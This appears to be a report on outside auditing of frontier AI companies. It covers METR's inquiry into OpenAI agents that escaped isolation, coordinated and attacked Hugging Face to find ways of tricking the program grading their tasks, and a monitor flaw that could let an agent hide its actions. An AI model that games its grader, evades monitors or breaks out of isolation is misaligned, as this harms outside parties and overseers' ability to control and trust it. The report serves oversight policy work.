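METR has also worked inside OpenAI, which brought it in after a serious security incident in July 2026. That September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside assessors the kind of access an employee has. The company then dismissed three employees who worked on safety, two of whom say it objected to how they had dealt with outside safety groups. In November it signed agreements with four organisations that give them less access than Altman had promised.

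### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and were looking for clues on Hugging Face's servers about how to trick the program that marked their work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI took at least a week from the first misbehaviour to discover that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. California has since sued OpenAI over this and other incidents.

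OpenAI asked METR to find out how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. As usual, METR took no payment, but the team used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

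The extra visits gave the investigators much better evidence. At first they had about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's actions and written reasoning), which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. The check gives readers some idea of how much the investigators could have missed, as the non-polio rate does in polio surveillance.

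Three people could not read that much material in six days, since many of the transcripts were millions of words long. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and checked what they could by hand. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so its summaries may have been too charitable. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also running Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They still thought they could not have done the work in six days without AI.

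OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation. The investigators could examine events from 26 June to 13 July, but agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators also could not assess the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal inquiry or its planned repairs. They therefore produced a detailed account of what the agents did during the attack, not an audit of OpenAI.

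The investigators published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts the outside report at 91 pages and OpenAI's at 37. METR had neither seen OpenAI's report in advance nor checked it. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the outside report. For example, it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased the rest. They also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in after an accident had affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

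METR and Redwood did a second assessment at OpenAI that summer, on worse terms. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each tested the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. The researchers could not disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary, and they had not verified the company's statement that it had fixed the weaknesses in the safeguards it was using.

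### Four agreements

On 12 September Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving independent evaluators much wider access. The Hugging Face attack had strengthened the case for this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing models shortly before release could not have caught the attack, which arose much earlier in development.

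OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo Research studies whether AI models might act against their developers. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses their inner workings. Much of METR's work will concern reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

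The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and OpenAI's announcement as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | Question | Length | Access to systems and staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Four months | Agreed code, training data and model versions; staff chosen by OpenAI | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
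| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and do its monitors work? | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | For the first, model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating? | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | One report; OpenAI may ask for redactions; nothing on models used only internally |
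| Goodfire | What do the models' inner workings show about problems in training? | Continuing collaboration | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were running a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. An assessor working under Transluce's terms could not have published its findings about that model, but it could have reported them to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

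In other respects Transluce has better terms. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment. It can also take disputes directly to the committee. Its report will list the access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions.

Goodfire acts more like a consultant. Its main readers are OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders won't learn much from it about whether the company is keeping its promises.

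### What Apollo can repeat

Apollo is sending six people to examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo had proposed essentially the same claims in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), six weeks before the agreement. Apollo therefore had a large part in choosing the claims, but OpenAI controls most of the evidence.

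OpenAI also lets Apollo publish something an employee said only if Apollo can establish the fact independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement confirming it.

Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was off for two days during a training run. Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word. If it has monitoring records that show the gap, it has established the fact for itself and can report it, subject to redaction. Without the records, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that Apollo couldn't confirm something about the monitoring, but they might not learn that the monitor had been off.

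There are good reasons for such a rule, since the engineer might have misremembered or been thinking of a different run, and a formal statement makes the company answerable if it turns out to be false. But the rule makes Apollo most dependent on OpenAI's cooperation where Apollo has the fewest records. By asking for an attestation, Apollo also reveals what it has heard. If only a few authorised employees could have known about the monitor, OpenAI might easily guess who mentioned it.

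### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

A promise of access is easier to check than most safety commitments, because the assessors know what access they have received. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. The other agreements also let assessors see less than an ordinary OpenAI researcher could.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained about the assessors' access in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that it was very narrow, that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the staff's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches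 them.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects that OpenAI can approve or reject many of the assessors' team members. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. This complaint about staffing seems the weakest, because OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable for people who will see trade secrets. The magazine has a better point about METR. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October.

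The lack of internal messages matters more. Technical records can show that agents were using unauthorised message boards in May, but are much less likely to show which employees noticed, whom they told, and why the problem continued until July. An auditor would want to know this because a company's controls include people as well as software.

OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not yet on the approved list. The industry has not agreed on a standard, but several proposals already existed, including the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a separate standard published by the forum. Altman's promise didn't depend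 on an industry standard, since OpenAI already knows what its own employees can see.

OpenAI may still keep the promise. It calls these agreements a first phase, and Transluce expects a more complete assessment with wider access in early 2027. The agreements may also satisfy a different commitment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the agreements support its duties under the White House Accord. The accord doesn't specify how much an outside assessor must see, so a company could comply with it while falling well short of what its chief executive had promised.

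By early December, one of the assessors had joined the argument. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of treating one part of one model's training as the whole scope of the assessment. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said that assessors had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, its transcripts and monitors, and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

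Neither man named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right. But records of a training run could address only part of what Apollo is supposed to check, because they would not show whether models tried to subvert control later, when employees were using them. Chen's reference to initial access may mean that such records will come in the second stage. Nightingale's researchers, however, expect Apollo to have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

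That would still be useful if Apollo explained why. As of 5 December, none of the four assessors had published a report under the November agreements, and Apollo's final report had no announced date.

### Three dismissals

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October that it had dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), the company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

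Korbak's account appears in full in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

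Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he denies sharing the company's intellectual property and calls the stated reasons a pretext. The three employees' letter to OpenAI's safety bodies says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

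Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* prints OpenAI's fuller statement of 9 October, in which the company denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI said its investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described, but gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

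The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. An employee whose job is to talk to METR can still give it something he shouldn't, and a company can use a minor breach of its rules to remove a critic. The former employees Korbak and Balesni both worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That has not happened so far, and METR was among the assessors OpenAI announced five weeks later.

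The effect on other staff may last longer. Wang warned that anyone at OpenAI who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". Even if OpenAI was entirely justified, its employees have to guess which conversations are safe, because it has not said publicly what the three did wrong.

An assessor can only request records that it knows exist. During the Hugging Face investigation, the team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to find out how the company had put together the data it was providing. METR found these researchers forthcoming. Without such conversations, someone reading the first 285 transcripts might have thought they fairly represented the whole attack.

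An approved list makes it harder to find employees who know about a problem that neither the assessor nor the company's managers have thought of. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Employees who aren't on the list can still approach Apollo, but only if they are willing for OpenAI to know.

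## Proposals for a private AI auditing system and ways to pay for it

METR and OpenAI's four assessors each negotiated their own terms, so readers can't easily compare their findings, and the companies can let the arrangements lapse. Several groups want to replace these one-off deals with a private auditing industry, in which firms and non-profits would check every leading developer against common standards. The most detailed plan comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American think tank that Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, co-founded in 2025. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute wants to make outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal, mostly by designing and piloting them rather than by becoming a large auditor itself.

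### Auditing the company as well as the model

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors check whether a company's safety and security claims are true, and whether its conduct meets its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models.

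The main argument is that an auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the company, which may be running a riskier model that the auditor never sees. An audit of OpenAI's public products, for example, would have missed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack six months later.

A company may also loosen a filter or give a model a new tool the week after the audit. Components that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination. For example, a model that refuses dangerous requests in conversation may still carry out a long series of tasks that each look harmless but are dangerous together. Good safeguards on the public product are also of little use if a thief can copy the model from a research server and run it without them.

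Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions on which each conclusion depends, and to withdraw the conclusion when those conditions change. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count that against the company, as financial auditors do. Such a rule would help an assessor such as Apollo, which can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something but has no agreed rule for what readers should infer from the refusal.

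Several of the paper's 48 authors work at METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that would get work from such a system. That is a reason to be somewhat cautious about how much auditing they recommend, but it doesn't affect the argument about models and companies.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can judge how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, because two auditors can both report finding no serious problems after doing very different amounts of work.

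| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the auditor can use | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Deeper access to key systems; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions; interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
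| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The inner workings of all models; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and nobody has tampered with it |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records from the hardware; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat |

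The levels measure how confident an auditor is in its findings, not how safe the company's systems are. An auditor could reach AAL-3 and conclude that a company's safeguards are terrible. A customer who sees "AAL-3" in an advertisement might easily mistake it for a safety rating.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's research speed used internal data and interviews, and met much of what AAL-2 requires. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI look closer to AAL-1. Even METR's embedded team at Anthropic falls short of AAL-3, because Anthropic withholds details of model architecture.

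The paper acknowledges that its cost estimates are loose, and they may be too low. The six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which would take up most of an AAL-1 budget and leave little for salaries.

### One claim at each level

The developer in the earlier example promised to test each new model, before release, for the ability to help make a biological weapon. It might then announce that its latest model exceeded the threshold and that a filter now blocks dangerous answers.

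At AAL-1, the auditor spends three weeks questioning the model. With the filter off, the model gives useful help with a weapon, so the filter is needed. With the filter on, all the auditor's attempts to get such help fail. The auditor can report finding no way past the filter in three weeks, but has only the developer's word that it tested the model before release and that customers get the same model and filter.

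At AAL-2, the auditor also sees test logs and the record of the release decision. According to the logs, testing ended nine days before release, and staff in two departments separately describe how managers approved the release. The auditor repeats some of the developer's tests and gets similar results, which makes it less likely that the developer reported only the good ones. The auditor also uses statistical patterns in the model's answers to confirm that the audited model is the one on sale. The auditor can then report that the developer kept its promise for this release. But the developer might supply one large customer with an unfiltered version that was not in the auditor's sample.

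An auditor at AAL-3 can search for such versions. It also tracks how the developer uses its chips, so a large undeclared training run would show up as unexplained computing time. If an engineer loosens the filter, software alerts the auditor, and the certificate lapses until someone has checked the change. These measures would catch most concealment, but not if the developer had corrupted the monitoring software.

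AAL-4 is for a developer that the auditor expects to cheat. The developer's chips produce records that nobody can alter without being detected, inspectors arrive without warning, and employees can earn a reward for revealing hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues envision it for agreements between the United States and China, where each side would trust little of what the other says.

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for ordinary safety promises, because it adds the records and interviews that can show whether the developer did what it said.

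### Checking a company against its own framework

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) considers a narrower check, the compliance review, in which an outsider assesses only whether a company follows its own safety framework, not whether the framework is good enough. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews. Homewood and colleagues suggest three versions.

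| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluator | A Big Four firm and specialists in the relevant risks |
| Evidence | Public documents and organisation charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also evidence of daily practice, and technical systems |
| Method | Compare conduct with the framework as written | Check a short list of specific controls | Check a full list of controls |
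| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company falls short | No delay to its plans | It delays some actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays some actions until it complies in the key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A control is a specific measure that a reviewer can mark as present or missing. For a promise to test before release, the controls might be a dated test log for the final version of the model, a named manager's signature on the results, and a release system that rejects any model without that signature. Without such a list, reviewers have to decide for themselves what a phrase like "appropriate testing" means, and they may disagree.

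The minimalist version would be almost useless to outsiders. A developer could fail the review, release its model on schedule and still truthfully announce that a leading accounting firm had reviewed its compliance. Homewood and colleagues offer it as a cheap starting point, and managers might learn something from it, but it could give the public false confidence.

An advantage of the fuller versions is that staff sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they haven't raised with senior managers, though others may censor themselves. The main drawback, apart from fees and staff time, is the security risk, since a reviewer who has seen a company's defences knows where they are weak. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They think careful controls on what reviewers can see and take away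 would deal with much of the risk.

Any compliance review shares a weakness with Nestlé's audit commission, which judged the company against an agreement that had a gap. A developer can pass by following a weak framework, or by weakening its framework before the review. Since Homewood and colleagues wrote, Anthropic has dropped its pledge to pause, so a reviewer today could find it fully compliant without checking that pledge.

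### A standard for the evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, which organised the September open letter on embedded evaluators, had already published a standard for evaluations, AEF-1. According to Brundage and colleagues, the standard bars payment that depends on the results and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer. Evaluators must also be free to choose their own methods and decide what counts as passing, rather than just confirming tests the company has picked.

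Brundage, whose colleagues at AVERI helped to write AEF-1, calls it an early "bronze standard". He wants a "gold standard" detailed enough to specify, for example, when auditors should see information about training and whether they should work on company laptops. Nine months later, Anthropic and METR decided the laptop question for themselves.

A voluntary standard helps readers compare evaluators' terms, but it can't stop a careless evaluator from working. Brundage and colleagues want a body that accredits auditors, inspects their work and can withdraw their accreditation. They suggest that the body be a non-profit, so that it could pay enough to attract experts, and that the government approve its standards.

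### Government-licensed verifiers in California

Fathom, an American non-profit, has promoted a related system in which a government would license private "independent verification organisations" to judge whether AI systems are safe enough, and could withdraw the licence of any that did the job badly. These organisations could revise their tests much faster than a legislature can revise a law.

Fathom sponsored a California bill, SB 813, to set up such a system. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, an early version might have protected developers from liability in lawsuits over models that a licensed body had certified. This would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer for certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient verifier. People injured by a carelessly certified model would then have borne their own losses.

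By June 2026 the bill instead proposed a seven-member state commission that would write standards for auditors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists two seats for AI businesses and one each for academia, civil society, workers, the state accountancy board and the attorney general. AI safety groups supported the bill and technology trade associations opposed it.

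Legislators had removed the commission by the time Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the final text, under which a state agency designates the verifiers and can suspend them for conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor security. Civil society therefore lost its seat on the commission and is now one of several groups that the agency consults "as appropriate". The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

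The final law doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier. The protection from liability has been reduced to one sentence, under which an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) suggests that courts may count an audit in a developer's favour, but notes that the meaning is unclear. An injured person could presumably also cite an audit that found a fault the developer never fixed, which might deter some developers from being audited.

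Verifiers must report every year on their methods and on changes to their governance and relevant funding. If they redact anything, they must say what kind of information they removed and why. But the annual reports don't have to include what verifiers found at each developer, so they will help the public judge the verifiers more than the developers.

On 18 September Newsom ordered the agency to publish its criteria for verifiers by May 2027, eight months earlier than the law required. He also asked for recommendations by mid-November on whether to require frontier developers to accept verifiers on their premises. If California did, those verifiers would need the licence created by SB 813, which is not yet in much demand.

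### A small field and a very large contract

Organisations that check AI developers have had little money compared with the companies they check. In October 2024, RAND (2024) announced that the Audacious Project, a philanthropic fund housed at the conference organisation TED, had committed about $38 million to METR and RAND for joint work on evaluating frontier models. *Fortune* reported that AVERI launched with $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, meant to cover 14 staff for two years.

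On 18 September 2026, the day of Newsom's order, Anthropic announced a deal with the consulting firm Accenture to build capacity for embedded evaluation. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, more than ten times the entire 2024 commitment to METR and RAND. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and safeguards and assess whether the models pursue goals their developer didn't intend.

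Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent. But in the long term, the company argues, "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR would fund its own participation in embedded evaluation.

Apart from the question of payment, a damning report on Claude would hurt Accenture's own sales. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In an earlier commercial partnership, the two companies agreed to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* adds that Accenture launched a security product built on Claude in March 2026, and expected its work with Anthropic and other AI partners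 to more than double in the coming year.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, published on the same day as the deal, would rule Accenture out because of this other business. Anthropic's own proposals may exclude it too. In June 2026 the company published a framework for a law that would bar evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer, though it is debatable whether selling a developer's products counts as a financial interest.

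Accenture can hire and train people quickly, which METR cannot. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* also notes that the deal isn't exclusive, so Anthropic can bring in other evaluators. Accenture could do much useful testing, especially where anyone can repeat the test. It is much less suited to judging whether Anthropic has kept a promise, because readers would have to rely on Accenture's judgement.

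### Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world in 2001, is the best-known warning about auditors that also sell other services to their clients. It audited Enron, an American energy company that hid its debts and inflated its profits. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work, so a partner who challenged the accounts would have put both fees at risk. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed Enron documents, and the firm had all but closed by the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

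Accenture began as Andersen's consulting arm. It separated before Enron collapsed and had no part in the Enron audit, but its position with Anthropic is closer to Andersen's position with Enron than an independent evaluator's should be.

In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues take this board as a model for AI. Companies still pay their own auditors, but a committee of independent directors has to choose them. The White House Accord adopts the committee of independent directors but not the consulting ban or the inspectors.

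### Who could pay instead

| Who pays | How it would work | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audited company | It hires an auditor, as Anthropic hired Accenture | Money is available at once | The auditor wants the company to hire it again |
| A pooled fund | Developers pay a levy to a separate body, which pays the auditors | No company pays its own auditor | Companies can leave unless a law binds them |
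| Philanthropy | Donors support evaluators such as METR | The evaluator has no paying client to please | Donors can stop, and there may not be enough of them |
| Insurers | They require or pay for an audit before covering a developer | They lose money if the auditor misses something | They have little reason to look at harm beyond the policy's limit |
| Government | Taxes pay for audits | Developers can't withdraw the money | Politicians can cut it or use it to influence the auditors |

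AEF-1 and SB 813 allow the audited company to pay the auditor as long as the amount doesn't depend on the findings. Brundage and colleagues think this isn't enough, because an auditor can still expect to lose future work or access after an unfavourable report. They would require someone else to pay for AAL-3 audits, so Accenture's present arrangement with Anthropic couldn't reach that level however much access Anthropic gave it. They called for progress on other ways to fund audits by the end of 2026.

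Financial auditors also limit how much they earn from any one client, typically to 10% or 15% of their fees. This is difficult in AI because there are so few clients. An evaluator that worked only for the six signatories of the White House Accord, in equal shares, would get about 17% of its income from each. Accenture, by contrast, has annual revenue of around $70 billion, so even if it received Anthropic's whole $1 billion, the $200 million a year would be only about 0.3% of its income. A limit on dependence therefore favours big firms with many other products to sell, but a ban on other business with developers would exclude many of those firms. A pooled fund would make small evaluators less dependent on individual developers without excluding more of the big firms.

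Paying for such a fund shouldn't be difficult at the lower levels. If AAL-2 audits cost $1 million each, auditing all twelve developers with published frameworks would cost $12 million, less than a third of what METR and RAND received in 2024. Even at several times that price, finding enough qualified auditors and getting every developer to join would be harder than raising the money. If the fund were voluntary, a large contributor could also withdraw just after a critical report, which would bring back the pressure the fund was meant to remove.

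Philanthropy has supported the most independent work so far, including METR's. AVERI's donors include Fathom, an AI insurance company, and some current and former employees of frontier developers, though none provides most of its funding. These donors could all have views on what auditors should conclude, or at least on how many audits there should be. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, argues in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need a viable business model.

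American fire insurers helped to pay for early safety tests of electrical equipment at what became Underwriters Laboratories, because faulty wiring was burning down buildings they covered. An insurer of AI developers would have the same reason to want accurate audits, but only for losses up to its policy's limit. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer loses no more from a $50 billion disaster than from a $1 billion one, so it has no financial reason to pay for extra checks to prevent the larger one. Insurers may also exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide soon whether to allow such exclusions, and to buy frontier AI only from companies with explicit cover for these risks.

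### A trial with polluting factories

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays the auditor comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2013. Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

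The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants for two years. They left about half the plants under the usual rules and changed several things for the rest:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Engineers from independent institutions measured pollution again at a random sample of plants, soon after the auditors' visits, to check their readings.
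4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, which is hard to explain as honest error. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and were more truthful under the new ones. This suggests that the improvement came from the rules rather than from the trial happening to use more honest auditors.

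The plants with the new audits also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. The improvement was modest, but it came from changing only the audits, not the pollution limits or penalties. Gujarat introduced random assignment more widely in 2015.

The researchers made most of the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. A pooled fund for AI audits might achieve much less without random assignment or repeat checks.

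### What would carry over to AI

Repeat checks would be the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. A second evaluator could rerun a random sample of the first evaluator's tests on a saved copy of the model, without revealing in advance which tests it would choose. This would work well for questions such as whether a filter blocks dangerous answers, but less well for judgements about a company's culture or how managers reached a decision, because two careful people can interview the same staff and disagree. The engineers in Gujarat could measure chimney emissions against a legal limit, while AI auditors have no standard as clear for most of what they assess.

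Random assignment is harder because only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier developer, and they specialise, whereas Gujarat had many auditors who could all do roughly the same job. A lottery might send experts on models' inner workings to inspect a biosecurity programme. Developers would also object to giving their secrets to an evaluator they hadn't vetted. More practically, an independent body could choose from a list of qualified evaluators, and the developer could object only on stated grounds, such as security or a conflict of interest.

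The biggest difference is that the plants in Gujarat had to accept an audit, and the regulator could fine or close them, so they had good reason to reduce pollution once the auditors reported it accurately. An AI developer could respond to a stricter auditor by leaving a voluntary scheme. Changing who pays would probably make AI audits more honest, but developers won't necessarily act on them unless a government requires the audits and can punish a bad result.

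## Government testing and laws that require outside audits

Governments can require audits and punish developers that fail them, but until recently they tested frontier models only when developers let them. The EU gained stronger powers in August 2026, and Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028. Most American laws and bills on auditing would leave the work to private organisations, usually ones that the developer hires.

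### Two institutes that test by agreement

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is part of the government's technology department. Its researchers test whether models can help with hacking or biological weapons, and try to get past the models' safeguards. The institute isn't a regulator and doesn't certify models as safe. It wasn't set up by an Act of Parliament, so it has relied on developers to give it access.

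Its American counterpart, also founded in 2023, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and told it to focus on national security and American competitiveness.

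The British institute had trouble getting early access in 2024, partly because the Bletchley promise had specified so little. In February, the *Financial Times* reported that developers wanted to know how long the tests would take and how the institute would give feedback. Access improved later in the year, when the two institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results.

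Some of the testing has led to fixes. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. When combined with another attack, the flaws let an outsider take control about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

But developers still control when testing happens. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and later told *Time* that it had given the British institute the model only after release. That August, the campaign group PauseAI UK published a letter in which sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The institute has good reason to leave such complaints to campaigners, because it needs Google's cooperation for its next test.

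Neither institute can order a developer to hand over a model or delay its release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to make developers submit models to CAISI before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would have almost no effect if CAISI were understaffed. The think tank also notes that with only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be faster to set up than a new private industry.

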